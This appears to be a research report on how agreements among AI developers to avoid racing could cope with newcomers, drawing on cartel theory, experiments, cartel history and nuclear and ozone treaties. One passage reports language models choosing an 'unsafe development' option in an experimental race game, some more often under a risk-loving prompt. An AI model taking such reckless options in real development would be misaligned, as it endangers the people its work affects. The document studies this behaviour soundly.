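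The bargain is less suitable for a non-racing agreement than it looks, because in the model only the laggard holds back while the leader continues towards transformative AI. If the leaders also slowed to half speed, they would have half as many new discoveries to share, so the newcomer would get less for its restraint. They could make up the difference by sharing older discoveries, but that would shrink their lead.

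The other problem with sharing technology is that it spreads the technology. Suppose a newcomer starts eight months behind leaders who move at half speed for two years. If it takes money and does no research, it ends up 20 months behind. If it takes technology on Stafford and Trager's terms, it stays eight months behind, which makes it more dangerous if the deal then collapses. The leaders can't remove this risk without weakening the deal, because they keep sharing in order to stop the newcomer from resuming the race.

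Shared technology can also spread further than intended. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. They mention that a leader could let the laggard use a technology without explaining how it works. With AI models, however, the laggard could use that access to copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

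### Fighting a newcomer

Like the threat to punish a breach, a threat to fight is empty if the leaders wouldn't want to carry it out. In an example from Rasmusen's chapter, an incumbent earns 100 if nobody enters. If a firm enters and the incumbent tolerates it, the entrant earns 40 and the incumbent 50. If the incumbent starts a price war, the entrant loses 10 and the incumbent earns nothing. Once the entrant has arrived, the incumbent would rather earn 50 than nothing, so the entrant has no reason to believe the threat.

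A reputation for fighting can change this. The economists Kreps and Wilson modelled an incumbent with outlets in many towns, where an entrant can try to enter one town after another. If there is even a small chance that the incumbent always fights, an ordinary incumbent will also fight in the early towns, because giving way would show the entrant that it could safely enter all the rest. With the payoffs above, the entrant stays out if it believes the chance of a fight is above 80 percent. More possible entries make the threat to fight more believable but make buying out the entrant less worthwhile.

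Firms that have an agreement also have to fight newcomers together. Economists who study cartels usually ask whether the members will cheat each other. In a 1989 paper on collusion under almost free entry, the economist Joseph Harrington instead studied what Harrington (2004) describes as avoiding entry when a cartel raises its price. According to *Are Judges Smarter Than Economists?* (Kleit and Coate, 1991), he found that colluding firms can ignore entrants with small sunk costs (costs that a firm can't recover by leaving) if the entrants expect prices to fall once they arrive.

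*How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos, 2014) shows how such a threat can work. The cartel's members respond to entry as they would to cheating by a member, with a price war harsh enough to reduce the entrant's future profit to zero. The entrant could then never recover its entry cost, however small, so it stays out and the war never happens. The threat is believable because the members return to high profits after the war, and a member that refused to take part would restart it. The threat works only if the members all expect this extreme response from each other.

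The leaders also have to respond before the newcomer has earned back its entry cost. In the example with three leaders, the newcomer's discounted profit of 4 is 0.4 per period at a discount factor of 0.9. With an entry cost of 3, it needs 14 periods to break even, so the leaders can wait 13 periods before they drive its profit to zero. If the entry cost falls to 0.5, they can wait only one period. At the estimated sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall by the same factor in a year, although a newcomer also has to keep improving its models to keep its customers.

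Instead of fighting a newcomer, a cartel can break up when one enters. In the market described by Correia-da-Silva and colleagues, on the same scale as before, an entrant earns 12 if the two members admit it to the cartel and 9 if all three compete. An entrant that expects 9 rather than 12 waits until the market has grown by another third, which takes about three periods at 10 percent growth. The members may do best by never colluding, since two competing firms earn 16 each and three colluding firms earn 12 each. But if AI leaders gave up their restraint to keep newcomers away, they would already be racing.

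The leaders can fight newcomers by cutting the price of their existing models. This doesn't advance the frontier, but the lower profits may leave less money for safety work. If the leaders instead develop better models faster, they break the agreement they are trying to protect.

Price cuts work best against a newcomer that is short of money. *Entry and Predation* finds that British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929 fought weaker entrants, those with less money, experience or size. The newcomers most likely to reach the AI frontier are probably rich companies or developers with government support, and a price war would do little to stop them. It would do even less to stop an open-weight developer that doesn't depend on selling access to its models.

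Firms that can drive each other out for good may also turn on their partners. In the earlier models, patient firms keep agreements more easily. But in *Collusion and Predation Under Cournot Competition*, a few firms can collude if they are moderately patient, while very patient ones prefer to destroy each other because they care more about the later monopoly. In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2017) finds that if nobody else can enter, patient firms that can go bankrupt fight at once until at most one survives. The possibility of entry can help them collude, because a newcomer is unlikely to defeat several incumbents. The prospect of a distant newcomer might therefore help two leaders keep their agreement, at least until the newcomer arrives.

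### Outspending a newcomer

Leaders can also try to acquire what a newcomer needs before the newcomer does. The economists Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will outspend a possible entrant in a race for a patent, because it has more to lose than the entrant has to gain. In the example with three leaders, the patent is worth 4 to the newcomer. The leaders together would pay up to 9 for it, but a leader bidding alone would pay at most 3 and lose.

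The winner of a patent race may never use the patent. Rasmusen describes an American caviar company that said in 1976 that it had developed synthetic caviar but would not sell it in the United States unless the Soviet Union introduced a synthetic caviar first. In Rasmusen's version of the model, the incumbent outspends the entrant only if the new product would earn the incumbent less than the old one does. If the new product is much more profitable, both spend the same amount, and the winner sells the new product.

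More capable AI models probably belong in the second category, since they have earned their developers far more than the models they replaced. If so, leaders who tried to outspend newcomers on research would be running the race that the agreement is supposed to prevent. Leaders could outbid a newcomer for chips or researchers without advancing capabilities, but only if they left some of them idle.

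Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that Gilbert and Newbery assume nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If firms can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. The incumbent then has to buy the patent from the entrant, which brings back the problem of firms entering just to be bought out.

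### More newcomers and cheaper entry

The three responses hold up differently as newcomers multiply and entry gets cheaper.

| Response | If more newcomers are possible | If entry gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Each purchase gives a shorter respite, so leaders offer less or stop buying | More firms can profit by entering to be bought |
| Sharing | Each newcomer needs its own deal, and one refusal can restart the race | Fewer laggards give up by themselves |
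| Fighting | One fight can deter many others | Leaders have less time to respond |

Stafford and Trager's model has only one laggard, so applying it to a larger group is guesswork. If everyone who has a discovery gets an equal share of the benefit, the leader loses less with each newcomer it adds: half of the value with the first and another sixth with the second. But the deal in their example works at a gap of exactly two discoveries, and several newcomers are unlikely to be the same distance behind. In the same example, a laggard with no hope of winning still gains 3.4 on average from a period of research, and loses 1.25 to research costs and accidents. As research gets cheaper, more developers will find it worthwhile even if they can't win.

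Fighting depends most on what happens after the first newcomer leaves. *A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Shalem, Spiegel and Stahl, 2011) considers a dominant firm that may face a new rival each time it drives one out. In equilibrium, the firm fights only if it also commits to deterring all future entry. A group of leaders would find that commitment harder to make than a single firm would, since each would prefer to let the others bear the losses from fighting.

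Leaders also can't easily keep several responses available. A newcomer that expects them to eventually buy it out has little reason to fear a price war, and one that expects free technology may enter the race just to get it.

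## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

The models assume that firms work out their own interests correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments with paid volunteers can test whether people behave that way, and whether larger groups fail to cooperate, as the $1-1/n$ condition implies. Many of these experiments are about prices, with each volunteer running a firm. As in the cartel models, keeping prices high is equivalent to holding back in a race.

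### Group size and talking

In experiments, pairs of firms that cannot talk to each other usually hold back output to keep prices up more than groups of four do. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports this result, and *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports the same pattern with two, four and six firms. Long experience doesn't seem to help the larger groups. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let groups play for 1,200 periods, pairs slowly learned to hold back, but no group of four did so permanently. On average, the groups of four produced more than theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate.

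Letting players talk changes the results a great deal. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, put 168 students at the University of Exeter into groups of two, four, six or eight. In each period, every student chose a price between 0 and 100, and whoever charged least sold to all 300 simulated customers. The main experiment had six groups of each size, which played 29 periods in silence and then 24 with a minute of typed chat before each choice. Nobody knew when either part would end, because after 20 periods there was always a 5 in 6 chance of another.

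| Group size | Average selling price without talking | Average selling price with talking | Average length of an agreement to charge 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 periods |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 periods |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 periods |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 periods |

Prices rose in all 24 groups once the students could talk, although nobody could enforce a promise. If the discount factor is taken to be the 5 in 6 chance of another period, four firms should be able to sustain a high price and eight should not. But groups of four failed to sustain one when they couldn't talk, and groups of eight kept prices far above zero when they could, though their agreements were short-lived. The discount-factor condition therefore seems to be a poor predictor of what a group will achieve unless one also knows whether its members can talk.

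Talking helped most in groups of four, where it raised the average price by 75 points. Pairs needed it less, and larger groups often failed even when they could talk. If this carries over to AI, a legal ban on discussing a slowdown would do the most harm when there are about four leaders.

The benefit of talking can last after the talking stops. Fonseca and Normann let six other groups of four talk first and then took the chat away. Without the chat, these groups had an average price of 67, though it declined over time, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. Two leaders who lost permission to talk might likewise keep to an understanding they had already reached, but a newcomer would not share that history. The groups in the experiment kept the same members throughout, so it compares small groups with large ones and can't show how an established group copes with a newcomer.

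The students punished cheating much less than players do in the models. In 19 cases, a group that had agreed on a price of 100 found that someone had charged 99. In eight of those cases, the others avoided a price war in the next period. One group of eight kept its price at 100 for 12 periods. Members then undercut that price in each of the next three periods, and each time the others threatened revenge but agreed to try again. After a fourth breach, two members set a price of zero, but the group never restored its agreement. Forgiveness saved some agreements after a single lapse, but this group forgave so often that its threats no longer deterred cheating.

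Agreements were easier to keep in the laboratory than they would be in the AI industry. All the firms were identical, and everyone saw every price immediately, so any breach was detected without delay. The students earned about £14 each for an hour's work, and people with more experience or more at stake may behave differently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes an earlier study in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers who took part.

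### A disaster at an unknown point

Breaking a price agreement costs the others money, but breaking an agreement not to race might also cause a disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether groups would avoid a shared disaster, using 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students first made a non-binding announcement of how many chips they intended to buy, then chose once how many to buy.

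A fair share of 15 chips cost €6, and anyone who bought fewer could expect to lose €15. Eight of the ten groups that knew all this avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it.

By contrast, when twenty groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, all of them suffered the loss. They bought about 80 chips on average, and 16 of them bought too few to have any chance of avoiding it. About four in five students also bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent when the threshold was known.

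The payoffs explain why. Let $w$ be the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by $1/w$, so its value to the student who buys it is

$$\frac{15}{w} + 0.05 \text{ euros}.$$

The expensive chips cost €1 each, so an individual gains from buying another only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. With a range of 100, a chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, so buying it would benefit the group but lose the buyer money.

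Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether such a dividing line exists. The success rates in the last column below are from *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025). The middle column applies the formula, except in the first row, where it shows the value of the chip that brings the total to 150.

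| Possible threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups succeeded only when the next chip was worth more than €1 to its buyer, and even then not reliably.

This is a problem for pacing, because real developers, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, don't know exactly where the safety threshold is. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, one small advance adds little to the chance of disaster, and the developer that makes it gets all the commercial benefit. Each developer can reason this way until together they have crossed the threshold. Disagreement about how bad a disaster would be may matter less, as long as everyone expects it to be bad enough.

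The students chose only once, so nobody could respond to a breach. Hurlstone and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the situation of developers, who can watch each other and adjust. They divided 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six, gave each person $40, and let them pay $0, $2 or $4 into their group's fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold was $120 reached it. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only three of ten groups raised $120, the average of the possible thresholds.

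Free-riding does not fully explain this second result. The groups raised $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have been best for them collectively, but even $107 left a 56 percent chance of disaster. The range of possible thresholds was so wide that complete safety would have cost them all their money. Developers who can't locate a threshold may face the same choice between accepting a substantial risk and giving up much more progress than proves necessary.

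Better measurement helps if it is precise enough. Halfway through, Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and four of those ten groups raised $120. They told others that it was between $108 and $132, and seven of ten raised $120. With so few groups, the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten better-informed groups raised the $132 that would have guaranteed meeting the threshold, although this required just $22 from each member.

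Developers could instead agree on a limit they can measure, such as a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, so that everyone would know where it was. Crossing it would not by itself cause a disaster, so penalties would have to enforce it, as the fear of disaster did in the laboratory. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise favour measures such as trade restrictions against countries that stay out of a treaty. Intermediate targets may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a target halfway through the game made groups slightly more likely to reach a known final threshold.

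### People and language models in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to AI, although its players could not negotiate an agreement. The 340 people who completed the online experiment played in pairs, with each person representing a company. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company in front won a prize, but it could lose everything it had earned if it had made unsafe choices. The maximum chance of this loss was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the experiment.

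In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players often chose the unsafe option even when it was a bad bet. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always develop unsafely can expect to earn less than half of what two safe players earn. Raising the maximum risk to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. If AI developers behave like this, warnings about danger will restrain them less than the models predict.

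The rival's choice in the previous round was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful mainly after both players had chosen the safe option, and this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, and neither establishes cause and effect. The stakes were also tiny, with a prize worth £2.

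*Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models into the same two-player race, with 60 individual records of play for each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. In another 180 races between OpenAI models with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number increased.

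These results are weak evidence about companies, because the models' choices depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead in the larger races, it chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time by default and 63 percent of the time when the prompt gave its company a risk-loving executive. A model may also play without understanding the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The newer models may do better, but plausible moves don't prove that they do.

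### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI in which players can negotiate, deceive and spy on each other. Teams represent technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Each turn, they secretly choose policies and research priorities, and a facilitator decides the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

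The facilitators found that teams could agree to slow down and focus on safety, but struggled to trust each other afterwards, and deception was common. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, by partnering with companies or nationalising them. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, and several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time. When a race had a clear loser, that side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

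The method is suited to finding such patterns, but not to measuring how often agreements survive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted the facilitators' recollections into themes and had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and co-wrote the paper, so their expectations could influence the results at every stage. Many players came from groups already concerned about AI risk, and such players may be unusually willing to cooperate or quick to expect betrayal.

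A game that lasts an afternoon also has a last round, so the players' frequent deception is better evidence about a race with a finish line than about one that goes on indefinitely.

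## The historical record: cartels and treaties that faced newcomers

Outside the laboratory, agreements among rivals to hold back have lasted for years and sometimes for generations. Most of the evidence concerns private cartels, whose members restrict output or fix prices. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared many samples of cartels and found average lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, but one among Swedish brewers lasted 50 years and one among South African cement makers lasted 40.

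### What ends a cartel

Economists have usually expected cartels to fail because their members cheat. In four samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement between members ended 24 to 59 percent of the agreements. New competitors and substitute products ended 16 to 41 percent, and never more than cheating and disagreement did in the same sample. Case studies of 19 industries seem to contradict this pattern. Of the 50 agreements they cover, just over a third ended mainly because new competitors entered the market, and only three because members cheated.

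The findings conflict largely because the studies categorize failures differently. The large samples count cheating together with disputes over prices and market shares, while the case studies count those disputes separately, as bargaining problems. In the case studies, bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the agreements and cheating ended three more. Together they account for roughly 30 percent, not far below the share for entry. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that entry and bargaining are the most frequent causes of failure. Members sometimes get better at bargaining with practice, but the danger of entry grows with time because outsiders have longer to respond to the cartel's high prices. An AI slowdown that survived its early disputes could still fail later because of newcomers.

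*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation by the authorities | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member confessing in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of outside producers | 7 | 6.4 |
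| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Three of the seven cartels that outsiders ended sold vitamins. Chinese producers had 3 percent of the world market for vitamin B6 in 1991 and 48 percent in 1993. By the first half of 1994, the B6 cartel's members had decided that their agreement was no longer viable.

The figure of seven probably understates the effect of newcomers. Monsanto entered the market for methionine, an animal feed additive, with a new liquid product and refused to join the cartel. The cartel soon had little effect on the price. One member, Rhône-Poulenc, was already under indictment for fixing vitamin prices, and it gave evidence about the methionine cartel to reduce its sentence. It kept quiet about a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. The authorities ended the methionine cartel, but Monsanto's entry had already made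 it hardly worth protecting.

### The cartels nobody caught

Economists know about all 81 cartels because authorities caught them. Cartels that collapse within months often escape notice, which raises the average life in the sample. Some cartels that were never discovered may have lasted longer than those in the sample, which would lower the average, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The case studies have a different bias, since scholars tend to choose industries with long or eventful histories and surviving records. Agreements in these studies lasted 14 years on average, but the median was only six. The average also depends on whether one counts agreements that were still running when the Second World War broke out. In a sample of 71 agreements made between the world wars, it was 8.3 years if they are included and 3.7 if they are not, partly because the longest-lived agreements were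 the most likely to be still running.

Levenstein and Suslow found no effect of the number of members on how long a cartel lasted, and they report that every earlier study of this kind had found the same. This conflicts with the models, in which an agreement gets harder to keep with every added member. Selection may also explain this conflict, because the samples contain only groups that managed to form a cartel. A group of 20 firms that never reached an agreement isn't in the data, and the large groups that did reach one often had a trade association to organise it. Two-thirds of the 81 cartels were also in highly concentrated industries. The data therefore suggest that a large group can last if it has an organisation to run the agreement, but they don't show that a tenth developer would be harmless.

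### How durable cartels were run

Cartels that lasted seldom relied on the threat of a price war, which is what keeps members honest in the models. In the sample of 81 cartels, a third had a compensation scheme, which set out in advance what members had to do when one of them sold more or less than planned. In the vitamin A cartel, a member that was ahead of its quota had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up, and if it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from them. Holding other measured differences constant, cartels with such a scheme had about one-seventh the hazard of collapsing without an investigation that other cartels had. The hazard was about four times as high for cartels that had punished a member for cheating as for those that had not.

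That counts against designing an AI agreement around the threat to race forever, though it doesn't prove that punishment destroys cartels, because cartels already in trouble have more occasion to punish. Developers could copy the vitamin scheme quite closely by requiring whoever gets ahead of the agreed pace to wait for the others.

Durable cartels also put a lot of effort into monitoring their members. About 80 percent of the 81 cartels exchanged data on sales, production or prices. Several in Europe used Fides, a company in Zurich, which collected each member's figures and sent back only the totals. Embedded evaluators would do a similar job, but research progress is much harder to measure than sales. The strictest arrangement was a joint sales agency that sold every member's output, so that no member could secretly cut prices. Cartels in seven of the 19 industries in the case studies used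 one, and most of those seven cartels were among the more successful.

At any given time, cartels that actively used a trade association were less than a quarter as likely as other cartels to collapse on their own, but two and a half times as likely to be broken up by the authorities, who could follow the paper trail.

A member's finances also matter. The hazard of collapse was more than three times as high if a cartel included a firm whose income did not cover its interest payments. A firm close to bankruptcy can't wait for future profits, so it behaves like a player with a low discount factor. General interest rates made no difference in this sample. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, however, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013 and found that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

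Members of an agreement can suddenly lose the power to punish those who break it. Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical and German producers had divided the world market for bromine. Once Dow saw that the war prevented the Germans from exporting, and so from retaliating, it began to sell in their territory.

### What cartels did about newcomers

Thirty-six percent of the 81 cartels tried to keep outsiders out or drive them away. Members of an electrical carbon cartel refused to supply graphite to an East German company that had begun to compete internationally after reunification. Makers of organic peroxides, whose cartel began in 1971, agreed that Akzo would buy two competitors, Nobel and Enichem, and that Laporte would buy a third, Aztec. Dividing up the purchases is one way to solve the problem in the buyout models, where each leader wants another to pay.

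It is unclear whether excluding outsiders helped cartels last. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* says in its text that cartels that excluded outsiders were somewhat less likely to break up, but its estimates show roughly double the hazard of collapse for these cartels. Most of these estimates are not statistically significant. Cartels also exclude outsiders when they feel threatened, so the threat, rather than the exclusion, might explain a higher hazard.

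A company attacked by a cartel has a strong reason to report it to the authorities. A cartel in insulated heating pipes tried to ruin Powerpipe, a competitor outside the cartel, by luring away its managers and interfering with its contracts. Powerpipe complained to the European Commission, which ended the cartel.

Cartels kept newcomers out most easily in industries that were already hard to enter. American salt producers in the nineteenth century tried every legal and illegal arrangement they could think of, but each collapsed within a year or two because anyone could start making salt. British shipping cartels lasted for decades. They tended to admit entrants whose owners had high social status, which perhaps suggests that leaders judge newcomers by more than the danger they pose.

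### De Beers and the cost of buying everyone's diamonds

The diamond company De Beers dealt with newcomers mostly by buying what they mined. Cecil Rhodes founded it in 1888 to combine the mines around Kimberley in South Africa. By the 1930s, its sales organisation in London also bought rough diamonds from other producers, decided how many to release each year and stored the rest. Levenstein and Suslow find that the diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down, longer than any other agreement in their case studies. During that time it took in new producers without disruption, and although members haggled over terms, cheating did not break it up.

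Even the Soviet Union, which found large deposits in Siberia in the 1950s, sold most of its exported rough diamonds through De Beers during the Cold War. When Zaire began selling independently in 1981, De Beers punished it by releasing enough similar stones to push down their price, and Zaire returned to De Beers two years later.

New mines eventually made this too expensive. The Argyle mine in Australia opened in the 1980s and soon produced more carats than any other in the world, though most of its stones were small and cheap. Its owners stopped selling through De Beers in 1996. Russian producers sold more and more stones outside their agreement with De Beers, and Canada's first diamond mine, Ekati, opened in 1998 and sold most of its output independently. By then De Beers held a stockpile worth almost $5 billion. In 2000 it announced that it would stop supporting the world price and compete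 for customers instead.

An invented example shows why a falling share was enough to end the policy. Suppose De Beers can raise the price of each of 100 diamonds by $2 by storing surplus stones, at a cost of $150. If it mines 90 of the 100, it gains $180, and the policy is worthwhile. If it mines 60, it gains only $120, while the other producers gain $80 and pay nothing. De Beers would then do better to stop, although the policy still benefits the industry as a whole. AI leaders who slow down have the same problem, because they make the sacrifice while outsiders get the same protection from disaster.

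De Beers also had two advantages that AI developers lack. It could keep diamonds off the market by storing them in a vault, but if a leading AI developer buys a rival and closes it, the rival's researchers can start another company. Diamonds also keep their value in storage, so De Beers could hope to sell its surplus later, whereas an AI model loses much of its value within a year or two as cheaper models match its performance.

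### The nuclear regime: leaders against newcomers

Two rival leaders can cooperate to stop newcomers without trusting each other much. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any. As Lee and Nacht (2020) describe the bargain, these other members also accept inspection of their nuclear materials, all members promise to share civilian nuclear technology, and the five must negotiate on disarmament.

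Countries supplemented the treaty with other measures. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by agreeing on common limits to what they would sell. In the 1970s the United States also pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to give up work towards a bomb.

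Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two older explanations of why the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty worked. The first is that the treaty is a grand bargain that most countries keep voluntarily because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. The second is that it is a cartel in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept everyone else out. Coe and Vaynman argue that both were needed. A few countries wanted weapons regardless of the consequences, so somebody had to coerce them, but the superpowers could manage this only because most countries needed no coercion.

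The superpowers also needed each other, because if only one had restrained its allies, it would have carried the whole burden while its rival took advantage. An example, again with invented numbers, shows the limits of coercion. Suppose stopping the spread of weapons has a value of 10 to each superpower, and coercing one country is a burden of 3 on the same scale. Together they can split the burden and coerce up to six countries, while either alone could coerce three. If 20 countries can build weapons, at least 14 have to comply voluntarily.

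Voluntary compliance in turn depends on coercion. A country willing to go without weapons may change its mind if it expects its neighbour to get them. Hal Brands highlights this point in his review in *Article Review Forum 68* (ed. Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, 2017). Countries hold back because they expect the great powers to stop others from gaining an advantage. Many AI developers may likewise be willing to slow down if someone restrains the few that never would.

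The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 64 members in 1970 and 188 by 2005, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). By then, more countries had given up nuclear weapon programmes since the treaty came into force than had begun them. South Africa dismantled weapons it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union. According to *Durable institution under fire*, more than 30 countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, and nine of them now have them.

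Four of the nine are newcomers that the regime did not stop. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. In Pakistan's case, American leaders had other priorities. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to the programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". When the United States failed to prevent a programme, it often tried to limit it instead, pressing Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their weapons hidden and untested. Leaders in AI might similarly have to settle for limits on how a newcomer uses or releases a system they could not stop it from building.

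Researchers disagree about how much of the restraint the treaty caused, because countries that never wanted weapons had the least reason not to sign. Cartel statistics are hard to interpret for much the same reason. Coe and Vaynman examined how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, optimists credit the treaty with attaching more serious consequences to cheating and giving domestic groups, such as power plant operators, a stake in compliance, while pessimists think it did relatively little.

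Historians also disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman think they did so because nuclear weapons had made allies such as France and China harder to control. Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the 2017 forum, gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the moment when each superpower became able to destroy the other. If Nuti is right, leaders cooperate against newcomers once they feel vulnerable, so the leaders in AI may not agree until they are seriously frightened.

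Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, question whether two enforcers were better than one. They argue that hold-outs could evade pressure while there were two superpowers, and that efforts to stop nuclear proliferation intensified after the Soviet Union collapsed. This counts against relying on a balance between several AI leaders, because a newcomer under pressure from one may find a protector in another.

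Enforcement has since become harder. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, credit American policy with helping to slow proliferation after 1945 but argue that the policy is losing its effect. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry between the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation that the regime was built on. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during the war of June 2025. Afterwards, one contributor to the European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026) asked whether the treaty would survive the "militarisation of non-proliferation".

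The treaty differs most from an agreement not to race in that the superpowers did not restrain themselves. Their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. The treaty is evidence that rivals can work together against newcomers, but much weaker evidence that they can restrain each other at the same time.

### The Montreal Protocol: making it better to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 took the opposite approach and tried to bring in every country. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept using cheap CFCs, and made them for export, while other countries paid to protect the ozone layer.

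Three provisions changed that choice. Article 4 restricts trade with non-members, first in the chemicals themselves and then in products containing them. Article 5 gives poorer countries more time, so they had until 2010 to end most use of CFCs, while rich members had until 1996. Since 1991, a fund financed by richer members has paid poorer ones the added cost of switching to substitutes. China and India had refused to join on the original terms, but the 1990 agreement on the fund persuaded both. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

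Barrett's example with ten identical countries helps to explain why this worked. With $k$ signatories, the advantage of staying out is

$$200\,k\,(k-2).$$

Suppose each signatory refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 1,500. With nine signatories, the outsider loses 13,500 in trade and gains 12,600 by avoiding its share of the effort, so the tenth country signs. The same penalty is enough at every earlier step. If a fund pays each country 4,000 for joining, a penalty of 1,000 per signatory is enough.

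The trade limits work because the penalty for staying out grows as more countries join. A small group can't impose much of a loss, so the first members need other reasons to sign. The United States government expected the benefits to Americans to far exceed the cost even if it acted alone, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could hope to sell the substitutes. Both facts made the threat to stop trading believable, because members who could replace CFCs lost little by refusing to buy them from outsiders.

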